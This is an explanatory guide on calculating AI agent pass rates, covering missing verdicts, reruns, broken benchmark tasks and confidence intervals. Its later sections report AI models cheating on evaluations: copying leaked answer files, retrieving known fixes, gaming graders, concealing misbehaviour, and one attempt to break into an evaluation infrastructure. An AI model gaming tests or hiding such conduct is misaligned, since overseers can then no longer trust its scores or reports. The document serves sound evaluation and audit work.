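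For categorical verdicts, Inspect has a measure that avoids the averaging by counting each scored run separately, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. Evaluators still need to calculate coverage from individual runs. In this example, coverage is 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. They should take the 500 from the test plan instead of adding up Inspect's counts, because the unscored count leaves out runs for which the scorer returns nothing at all. For pass^k, n must be the number of scored runs of the task, and pass^k cannot be estimated for a task with fewer than k scored runs.

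A similar problem can arise when several graders score the same run and one of them produces no score. Drupal's *Scoring and quality gates* documents evaluation software for Drupal, a system for building websites. The software averages the graders' scores for each question. If a grader could not run, the software leaves that grader out of the average, flags the question, and excludes the question from the pass rate that the gate uses. Without the flag, a question could pass on a few simple code checks while every AI judge was unreachable. The gate still fails if a grader that the team has marked as compulsory gave a failing score, because no missing grade could change that result.

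In Drupal's software, the gate also fails if fewer than half of the questions could be scored. This rule catches a major outage but is too lenient to catch much else. If 50 of 100 questions have scores and 45 of those pass, the pass rate is 90%, which clears the default threshold of 80%. If the other 50 questions had been scored, the rate could have been anywhere from 45% to 95%.

### Four pass rates from the same 200 runs

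The customer-service agent has at least four defensible pass rates.

| Rule for the 20 runs without a verdict | Calculation | Pass rate | 90% gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all of them | 168 ÷ 180 | 93.3% | Clears |
| Count timeouts as failures, exclude the rest | 168 ÷ 186 | 90.3% | Clears |
| Count all of them as failures | 168 ÷ 200 | 84.0% | Misses |
| Count all of them as passes | 188 ÷ 200 | 94.0% | Clears |

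The 90.3% pass rate best reflects the distinction between system and equipment, but with one fewer pass (167) it would have been 89.8%, below the gate.

Counting all the missing runs as failures gives the worst case, and counting them all as passes gives the best case. If evaluators planned N runs, of which S passed and M have no verdict, then the pass rate with full coverage would have been somewhere between S ÷ N and (S + M) ÷ N. This holds whatever caused the missing verdicts. The distance between the bounds is M ÷ N, the share of planned runs without a verdict, so 90% coverage always leaves a range of 10 points. (The bounds allow only for missing verdicts. A confidence interval deals with chance variation, which comes on top.)

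If both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, the missing runs can't affect the decision. Here the threshold falls between the bounds of 84.0% and 94.0%. To clear the gate with full coverage, the agent would need 180 passes, so at least 12 of the 20 missing runs would have to pass.

Identifying why each run produced no verdict narrows the range of possible pass rates. If the six timeouts count as failures, the best case falls to 182 ÷ 200, or 91.0%, and the agent needs 12 passes from the 14 runs that the equipment spoiled to pass the gate. At its usual rate of 93.3%, it would get about 13. That margin is too small to rely on an assumed pass rate when the company can regrade five of those runs and repeat the other nine.

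Evaluators can also work out in advance how much coverage they need. An agent that passes 93.3% of its scored runs clears a 90% gate in the worst case only if coverage is at least 0.90 ÷ 0.933, or about 96.4%. For 200 planned runs, that means at least 193 verdicts. For a danger gate that sets a maximum, evaluators check the upper bound instead.

### When hard tasks crash more often

Excluding the missing runs means assuming they would have passed at the same rate as the scored ones. This assumption is often wrong, because hard tasks usually take longer, need more tools and give the agent more chances to break something.

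Suppose that 160 of the 200 customer-service tasks are routine and 40 are hard, and that all 20 missing runs are on hard tasks. The agent passes 156 of the routine tasks and 12 of the 20 hard tasks that produced a verdict, so it passes 168 of 180 scored runs, or 93.3%. If it would also have passed 60% of the missing runs, it would have 12 more passes, and its pass rate with full coverage would be 180 ÷ 200, or 90.0%. In that case, the 93.3% is 3.3 points too high.

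In general, the error is the share of runs that are missing multiplied by the difference between the pass rate of the other runs and the pass rate the missing runs would have had. Here that is 10% × (93.3% − 60%), or 3.3 points. The error is zero if no runs are missing or if the missing runs would have passed at the same rate as the rest. If the 20 tasks that crashed were the hardest of the 40, the error would be larger than 3.3 points and the agent would miss the gate.

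Repeating the failed runs can show whether the failures were random. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and conventional optimisation programs design aircraft wings, which an airflow simulation then scored. No score came back for 4,009 of the 6,629 requests, in many cases because the software could not build the grid that the simulation needs. The team reran the original grid-building script on 1,913 distinct shapes that had failed, and 1,912 failed again. The failures therefore depended on the shape, and they were especially common for the unusual designs that optimisation tends to favour.

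Excluding failures like these would reward a method for recommending wings that can't be scored. Yang and colleagues therefore report both the share of each method's recommended wings that received a valid score and the average quality of the wings that did. Reporting a pass rate with its coverage works the same way.

### Anthropic's experiment with memory limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on infrastructure errors. When the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent carries out technical tasks by typing commands, its scores did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

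This happened because the two test setups enforced resource limits differently. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's setup guaranteed each sandbox exactly that amount and killed it as soon as it used more, so even a momentary spike in memory could end a run. The leaderboard's setup allowed temporary overruns.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell with each looser setting. These are the results at three of the settings.

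| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

As the limit rose to three times the recommended amount, errors fell by 3.7 points and the success rate stayed within the range of chance variation. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the runs that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway. The flat success rate is only weak evidence for this, because any gain would have been small and hard to detect. If a model passes half its tasks, preventing crashes in 3.7% of its runs would add less than two points even if those runs were as likely to pass as the rest. Better evidence comes from the crashed runs, in which Anthropic found that the agent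 typically explored, hit the limit and lost its sandbox without having made progress toward a correct solution.

For runs like these, counting crashes as failures gives a more accurate pass rate than excluding them, because few of the crashed runs would have passed. If a model passes 50% of its planned runs and 5.8% crash, excluding the crashes would raise its pass rate to 53.1%.

Above three times the recommended amount, the errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes could account for less than half of that gain, even if every run that no longer crashed had passed. The rest came from agents that could now use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

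In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some agents begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. The installation succeeds under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the sandbox runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents implement the mathematics from scratch and stay within the tight limit. The log would record the crash as an infrastructure error, even though the agent's choice of approach contributed to it.

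The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models, though its size varied. Anthropic also varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Those tasks need fewer resources, so one would expect a smaller effect.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the sandbox is killed. The two should be close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met that condition and removed roughly two-thirds of the errors. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the configurations match. A company testing its own product can simply use the limits under which the product will run.

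### Keeping every planned run in the denominator

Clinical trials have a similar problem with patients who stop taking a drug. If analysts dropped the patients who stopped because of side effects, the drug would look better than it is. In intention-to-treat analysis, they instead keep every patient in their randomly assigned group, whether or not the patient completed the treatment. Using planned runs as the denominator follows the same principle, since every planned run is counted regardless of how it went.

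Intention-to-treat analysis determines which patients count, but not what to record for a patient whose outcome is unknown. Recording a failure is a separate choice, and the customer-service agent's 84.0% depends on it. Patients may also drop out of a trial because of side effects, which patients outside the trial get too, whereas a crash in the evaluators' sandbox will never affect a customer. The 84.0% is therefore a useful lower bound but probably a poor estimate of how the agent would do with customers.

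*Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) reports results both as a share of all planned runs and as a share of the runs that produced a verdict. The study tested whether one AI model's review improves code written by another. It used 12 issues from open-source projects and two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Each model acted as author while the other reviewed, and each pairing attempted every issue twice, for a total of 48 planned runs. Forty runs ended with a verdict from hidden tests, and four of those passed. The pass rate is 8.3% (4 of 48) or 10.0% (4 of 40).

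The two figures are close only because so few runs passed. If all eight missing runs had passed, the rate would have been 25%. With OpenAI's model as author, none of the 18 scored runs passed and six more had no verdict, so the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. With Anthropic's model as author, four of the 22 scored runs passed and two more had no verdict, which gives a range of 16.7% to 25%. Because these ranges overlap, the missing verdicts alone prevent a firm ranking of the two pairings.

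Five of the eight runs stopped while the harness was checking whether a model's reply in the review stage had the required structure. The models in that stage were part of the system under test, so there is a good case for counting any badly structured reply as a failure. The harness had already tested the original code in those five runs, but its error handler overwrote the record, and the results were lost. Of the other three runs, two had model requests whose outcome was unknown, and the software that managed the runs interrupted the third. Shakhabov recommends saving the first test result before the review starts and choosing a rule for missing outcomes in advance.

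Sometimes an evaluator's infrastructure can't run some of a benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, reported that the model scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified. That score covered 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and left out 23 whose solutions could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI added that counting those 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%.

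The missing tasks mattered more in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported a score of 74.5% on all 500 tasks and noted that OpenAI's scores used only 477. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9%, again without the other 23 tasks. Over all 500, GPT-5 would have scored between about 71.5% and 76.1%. It would have needed to pass about two-thirds of the omitted tasks to match Claude Opus 4.1. That is quite possible, since it passed three-quarters of the others, but its 0.4-point lead was not evidence that it was better.

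To its credit, OpenAI named all 23 omitted tasks and left out the same ones for both models, so it did not choose them to suit GPT-5's results. Epoch AI has also had to leave tasks out. Its *SWE-bench Verified* describes an evaluation that excludes 16 tasks, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. The real effect is probably far smaller, because models had solved 11 of the 16 in earlier tests elsewhere. On the public leaderboard, removing the excluded tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

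Tasks left out of one evaluation can be restored in later ones. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but, according to Epoch AI, fixed the remaining problems and used all 500 for later models.

### When to run a task again

If the fault was temporary, rerunning the task is usually better than any rule for counting the missing run, because every task then stays in the denominator. In the example with 40 hard tasks, rerunning the 20 that had no verdict would produce about 12 passes and correct the pass rate from 93.3% to about 90%.

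Reruns do not help if the agent causes the crash. Suppose an agent passes a task in 60% of attempts, fails it in 20%, and crashes the sandbox in the other 20%. If the evaluators rerun every crash until they get a verdict, the pass rate will be 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, the same as if they had excluded the crashes. If they rerun each crash only once and count a second crash as a failure, it will be 72%. Both rates are higher than the 60% of attempts that would satisfy a customer.

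UK AISI gives a similar warning about Inspect's automatic retries. If a bug in the agent affects only certain inputs, those inputs get more attempts than the rest and may have a better chance of passing. Evaluators should check whether the retried runs have noticeably different results from the others.

A sound rerun rule names the causes that justify a rerun before testing starts, applies to every affected run whatever its result, and requires a record of each attempt. For the customer-service agent, it might say:

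- Rerun a task if the sandbox died while its memory use was below the limit.
- Use the same version of the agent and the same settings.
- The new result replaces the old one, whether it is better or worse.
- After two reruns without a verdict, stop and report the run as missing.
- Keep the logs of all attempts.

The rule has to ignore the result because people tend to investigate failures and leave passes alone. Suppose a network fault disturbed ten of the agent's 180 scored runs, and seven of those ten passed while three failed. A team that looks only at failures will find the fault in three runs and rerun only those. If all three then pass, the pass rate rises from 93.3% to 171 ÷ 180, or 95.0%, although some of the seven disturbed passes might have failed if they had been rerun too.

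Attempts need a limit because some faults recur. UK AISI describes evaluations in which a few runs hang, someone stops the process, and the restarted process hangs on the same runs. Inspect lets evaluators record such runs as errors and finish the evaluation. They can also set a maximum number of these errors, so that an evaluation doesn't count as complete when an outage interrupted most of its runs.

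Practices for logging errors vary. Inspect keeps the original errors in the record of a retried run. LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, describes using a setting to skip logging runs that end in an error, and then a script to rerun those tasks in the same experiment. With this method, nobody can check later how many attempts a task needed unless the team keeps another log.

Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, give an unusually full account of their rules. They work for Wajo AI and compared its personal assistant, Fo, with a version without guardrails, three base models and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Each of the six made 882 runs in a simulated world of businesses and people, where another AI model played the user. The rule for a run without a usable result depended on the cause:

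- If the simulated world failed, the team reran the task on a clean account, and the new run replaced the old one.
- If the wrong hosting company had served part of a run for one of the base models, the team reran it. There were 53 such reruns, with a limit on attempts and a rule for which attempt counted.
- If two AI graders disagreed, the run had no verdict and the team did not repeat it. Between 8 and 26 runs per assistant had no usable grade, mostly for this reason.
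- If the simulated user gave a wrong answer, the team excluded the run, but only from the measure that the answer could have affected.

The simulated user was wrong in 11% of its decisions, and Olieslagers and colleagues excluded 32 runs because of these errors. Putting those runs back moved no assistant's rate by more than 0.8 points. Excluding every run in which the simulated user had made any mistake moved the rates by up to 2 points. The ranking of the assistants did not change in either case.

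The stricter check matters more because the team's own rule was biased toward passes. It excluded a run only if the wrong answer could have changed something the run had failed. If a similar mistake helped an assistant pass, the run still counted as a pass.

Worst-case and best-case bounds can account for the runs without a usable grade, which neither check covers. The study's trust measure is the share of trap runs in which the assistant did nothing that the user had not agreed to. Each assistant had 180 planned runs, three for each of 60 traps. Fo passed 162 of its 172 runs with a result, or 94%. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the base models, passed 131 of 174, or 75%. If Fo had failed all eight of its missing runs and Claude Opus 5.5 had passed all six of its own, Fo would still have led by 90% to 76%.

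## Handling cheating runs and broken test tasks

A run can also end with a wrong verdict. Suppose the company reads the records of the customer-service agent's 168 passes and finds that in nine of them, the agent did nothing for the simulated customer. Instead, it found a file of expected results that someone had left in the sandbox and copied them into the database. The grader recorded these runs as passes because the database matched the expected results. A faulty test can also cause the opposite error by rejecting a correct refund.

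CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, divides cheating in evaluations into two kinds. In solution contamination, a model finds information that reveals the answer, as in these nine runs. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to score well without doing the intended work. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive. That definition suits a pass rate because a copied answer is poor evidence of ability, whatever the intent.

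### Three ways to count a run that cheated

Evaluators can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or discard it. The pass rate measures something different in each case. The figures below use the agent's 180 scored runs and exclude the 20 without a verdict.

| Treatment | Question it answers | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | How often did the agent do the task within the rules? | 159 ÷ 180 = 88.3% |
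| Success | How often did the agent get a pass by any means? | 168 ÷ 180 = 93.3% |
| Discarded | How often did the agent pass when it did not cheat its way to a pass? | 159 ÷ 171 = 93.0% |

A quality gate should, by default, fail a run in which the agent relied on a file of expected results. The real product will have no such file, so an agent that depended on one would leave the customer without a refund. But the failure only shows what the agent did in that run, and it might have handled the request properly if the file had not been there.

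Counting a cheating run as a success makes sense for a quality gate only if the supposed cheat is a legitimate solution that the task's author overlooked, like the airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found. For a danger gate, counting it as a success gives a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Some cheating is direct evidence of a dangerous skill. In one UK AISI cybersecurity test, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

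Discarding the run, like excluding a crashed one, assumes that the agent would otherwise have passed at its usual rate. It can also raise the pass rate if evaluators discard unsuccessful attempts to cheat as well. Suppose the agent also looked for the file in six of its 12 failed runs. Without all 15 cheating runs, its pass rate is 159 ÷ 165, or 96.4%, which is higher than before anyone noticed the cheating.

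### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of treatment had a far larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model has an estimated 50% chance of success. To estimate it, METR rates each software task by how long it takes a skilled person, records how often the model passes, and fits a curve of success against task length. A model with a two-hour horizon would pass about half of the tasks that take people two hours. In January, METR (2026) had warned against reading the horizon as the length of time a model can work independently.

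METR's standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures. It also calculated the other two versions.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Beyond 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's actual behaviour is the same in all three rows.

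Discarding runs made the estimate much less certain because a strong model passes most of the short tasks, so the long ones provide most of the information about its horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks. The remaining data gave little indication of where success drops to half, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

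METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure is based on the assumption that the model could not do any of the tasks on which it cheated. The 270-hour figure is based on the assumption that cheating is equivalent to doing the work, and it is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The 71-hour figure depends on the few long tasks that were left. The two lower figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected.

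METR's standard rule makes a model that cheats more look less capable. That would be strict for a quality gate, but it was lenient here because METR was testing for dangerous capability.

METR therefore based its conclusion about risk instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, so it did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

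That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than a working measurement would have been. The developer supplied the scores, and a trend is least informative about a model that departs from it. METR also reported the cheating and the model's tendency to conceal misbehaviour as findings in their own right.

Longer tasks should make a repeat less likely, provided they are also hard to exploit. In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

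### Finding the runs that cheated

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of agent harness. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, however, the model had only the second-highest cheating rate of the five models tested. The Decoder reports that it attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest rate. A model's cheating rate can therefore vary between evaluations, and METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence it.

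UK AISI used an AI monitor to read the records of its runs, and describes the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cheating. Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working often didn't mention the cheating either. UK AISI also has people review the records before it publishes any capability result.

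Cheating can be rare, so a reviewer who reads only a small sample of runs may miss it. If four of 200 runs involved cheating, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 65% chance of seeing none of them. CAISI recommends AI tools for this reason, and the International Network's guide says evaluators should check such tools against human labels on a representative sample.

Cheating distorts scores little if evaluators isolate the grader well. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, AI reviewers read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every case included in the count. Thirty-eight runs (1.3%) contained an attempt to cheat. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Eight attempts of other kinds earned a reward. The team set those scores to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

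### Closing the shortcut and running the tasks again

Rerunning the affected tasks without the shortcut is usually better than any of the three treatments. In the customer-service example, the company would delete the file and rerun the nine tasks. The agent already has 159 passes without the shortcut and needs 162 of 180 to reach 90%, so it would have to pass at least three of the nine.

A study by the coding company Cursor shows how informative a rerun can be. It used SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from past changes to real software projects, so an agent with internet access or the project's full history can sometimes look up the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without seeing which had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When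 Cursor removed the project history, blocked most internet access and reran the benchmark, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

If Cursor had counted the retrieved fixes as failures, the score would have been only about 32% (37% of 87.1%). The model could evidently solve many of those tasks itself, and looked up the answers because they were available. As a measure of the model's capability, 32% would therefore have been much less accurate than the uncorrected 87.1%.

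The sealed score is also imperfect. Blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately use, so cheating may not account for the whole 14-point drop. But sealing the environment cannot remove answers the model memorised in training.

Cursor also has a stake in the results of its own study, since it sells a coding agent, competes with the developers whose models it tested, and prefers its own private benchmark. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes a self-serving result less likely. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point. Jain adds that attempts to cheat became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

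In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on five sets of tests. They work for Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro. They call a pass "unearned" if the work does not show the ability the task is meant to test. They count it as a violation only if there is also evidence that the model knowingly used a trick that affected its grade, or was meant to. In one unearned pass, an agent wrote all seven tests a task asked for but put them in the wrong file. The grader should have caught this, but the agent had not cheated.

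Luo and colleagues examined 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 both passed. They found violations by Opus 4.7 on 24% of the tasks and by Fable 5 on 73%. The rate then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The models may not have had the same access to project histories and the internet, so Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better behavior.

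These rates count only tasks that a model passed, so when a model stops cheating on a task and fails it instead, the task leaves the denominator. Fable 5.1 had 13 fewer tasks in its denominator than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. On the remaining 36 tasks, Fable 5's rate was 67%, so the change in the denominator explains only a small part of the drop from 73% for Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1.

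Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks, and found that blocking one way to get an answer may leave another. In one task, they removed the answer from the project's history, and the original trick no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new runs found it. Evaluators therefore need to rerun a repaired task and audit the new passes. They should also check that an honest run can still pass.

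A developer can do most of this before reporting any score. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes finding leaks in all four agent benchmarks the company used. Poolside removed the leaked project histories and ran every reported evaluation on the repaired versions. It then audited the runs and found no significant amount of cheating.

### Tasks that are themselves broken

SWE-bench Pro has faulty tasks as well as leaked answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious ones, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, which produced a count of 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and this review produced a count of 249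 (34.1%). OpenAI found four main kinds of fault:

- The tests insist on details of the solution that the instructions do not specify.
- The instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce.
- The tests check too little, so incomplete work can pass.
- The instructions point toward the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

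The best models' score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is about 587 passes out of 731. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on tasks that the engineers judged broken. With the agents' lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56.

Tests that check too little cannot account for all 105 passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. At least 36 passes were therefore on tasks with a different main fault, and most of those other faults should make an honest pass harder. The model may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, but given Cursor's results, it probably looked some up.

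The faults also leave the model's real ability unclear. Its pass rate on the 482 sound tasks could be anywhere from 70%, if it passed all 249 broken ones, to 100%.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for stopping. First, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. Second, every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from some tasks, so all of them had seen part of the benchmark in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and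 the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

### Removing tasks after seeing the results

The main argument for removing a broken task is that its result reflects the test rather than the system. Broken tasks can also make a gate impossible to clear without cheating. The 59.4% in OpenAI's audit is 82 tasks. If no model can pass those 82 without cheating, the highest legitimate score on SWE-bench Verified is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and a 90% gate would block every model that doesn't cheat.

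Evaluators can't always find such faults in advance. SWE-bench Verified still contained faulty tasks after three experts had reviewed each one in 2024 to filter them out. Many problems appear only when a capable system does good work and still fails, or finds a shortcut that nobody had thought of. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was wrong or a task was easy to exploit.

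The argument against removal is that people look for faults where they dislike the result, as they do with reruns. Suppose the company examines only the customer-service agent's 12 failures and finds four in which a faulty test rejected correct work. Correcting those verdicts raises the pass rate from 93.3% to 172 ÷ 180, or 95.6%. Removing the four tasks instead gives almost the same rate, 168 ÷ 176, or 95.5%. If the company examines only the passes, it finds the nine copied answers, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 88.3%. If it examines both the failures and the passes, the rate is 163 ÷ 180, or 90.6%.

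Real audits are often one-sided in this way. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find faults that make scores too low. Luo and colleagues judged only passes, so their corrections can only lower a score. Each approach suits its purpose, but neither produces a corrected pass rate.

Broken tasks and unearned passes are also hard to identify consistently. OpenAI's two reviews of the same 286 tasks differed by 49. When two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate or unearned, they disagreed on five, and one of them was consistently harsher. A company that can choose between two lists of broken tasks after seeing the scores can choose the one that lets its model clear the gate.

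Changing the tasks also changes what the score measures. After METR's revision, which also added 73 tasks, the estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Readers can judge the effect because METR published the old and new estimates side by side.

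These problems are a reason to prefer repairing broken tasks to removing them, and to decide which tasks are broken without regard to who benefits. They don't justify keeping a task that evaluators know is broken. Rabanser and colleagues avoided most of the problem with their airline tasks by relying on errors that others had already found and excluding the same tasks for every model. Evaluators can also leave a benchmark unchanged and warn readers, as Epoch AI does by labeling SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" while still publishing scores for it.

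### An audit procedure

A company can deal with cheating and broken tasks in one audit:

1. Before the first run, write down what counts as cheating, what counts as a broken task, and how each will affect the pass rate.
2. Audit passes as well as failures. If there are too many to read, take a random sample of each and use the same standard for both.
3. Hide the system's name and the verdict from the reviewers. For a suspected broken task, have them judge the instructions, tests and reference solution before they see any run.
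4. Repair the task and run it again, or regrade the saved work if only the grader was at fault. Remove the task only if neither is possible.
5. Apply every repair or removal to all the systems in the comparison, including those whose scores it lowers.
6. Report the original and corrected rates, with the number of verdicts that changed in each direction.

The third step has precedents. Cursor's auditor did not see whether a run had passed, and OpenAI's engineers judged each task before seeing the automated analysis or a model's attempt. Hiding the system's identity is harder, because a reviewer may recognise a model by its style. It helps if someone outside the product team makes the judgments, especially when a release depends on them.

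For the customer-service agent, the company would report a pass rate of 93.3% as first graded and 90.6% after the audit, with nine passes changed to failures and four failures to passes. Both rates clear the gate. The company should specify in advance that it will use the corrected rate if the two ever fall on opposite sides of the gate.

When a release gate tests for dangerous capabilities, failed runs need the closest review, because a test that rejects correct work or a task that nobody could complete can make a dangerous model look safe. The developer also has little incentive to look for these faults.

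## Estimating how uncertain a pass rate is

Even if every verdict is correct, a pass rate depends partly on luck. The customer-service agent passed 168 of its 180 scored runs, or 93.3%. If the company had written 200 different tasks of the same kind, or rerun the original ones a day later, the agent would probably have passed a few more or a few fewer.

A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that allows for this uncertainty. If the whole test were repeated many times, the method behind a 95% interval would produce a range containing the true rate 95% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people often misread this as a 95% chance that the true rate lies in the one interval the company has computed.

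The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of runs counted. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. For 168 passes in 180 runs, the formula gives 89.7% to 97.0%.

A better default is the Wilson interval, which the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927. It contains every true rate for which the observed result would be less than 1.96 standard errors away from what one would expect. With z = 1.96, its two ends are:

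(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the customer-service agent, the result depends on which runs the company counts.

| Runs counted | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 180 scored runs | 93.3% | 88.7% to 96.1% |
| 186 runs, with timeouts as failures | 90.3% | 85.2% to 93.8% |
| 200 planned runs, with all missing verdicts as failures | 84.0% | 78.3% to 88.4% |

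The first two rates clear the 90% gate, but their intervals extend below it, so both would fail if the gate applied to the lower end of the interval instead of the rate.

The first and third intervals don't overlap, so at most one of them can contain the agent's true pass rate. The formula takes the denominator as given, so it accounts for chance in the runs the company counted but not for the error of counting the wrong runs. More testing would not fix this. With ten times as many tasks and the same share of missing verdicts, the first interval would shrink to between 92.1% and 94.4% and the third to between 82.3% and 85.5%, and they still wouldn't overlap.

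To cover both problems at once, the company can take the lower end of the interval for the worst case (168 of 200) and the upper end of the interval for the best case (188 of 200). This gives a range of 78.3% to 96.5%.

The formula also doesn't account for wrong verdicts. After the audit of cheating and faulty tests, the agent had 163 passes in 180 runs, and the interval became 85.4% to 94.0%. Changing the test hardware can also shift a score, as Anthropic's experiment with memory limits showed, and an interval computed from a single setup doesn't include this variation.

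### Small samples and perfect scores

Suppose 20 of the company's tasks check whether the agent verifies a customer's identity. Four methods give these 95% intervals if the agent passes 19 of the tasks, and if it passes all 20.

| Method | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
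| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The simple formula gives an interval that extends above 100% in the first case and has zero width in the second. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Twenty observations are too few for this approximation when the pass rate is near 100%.

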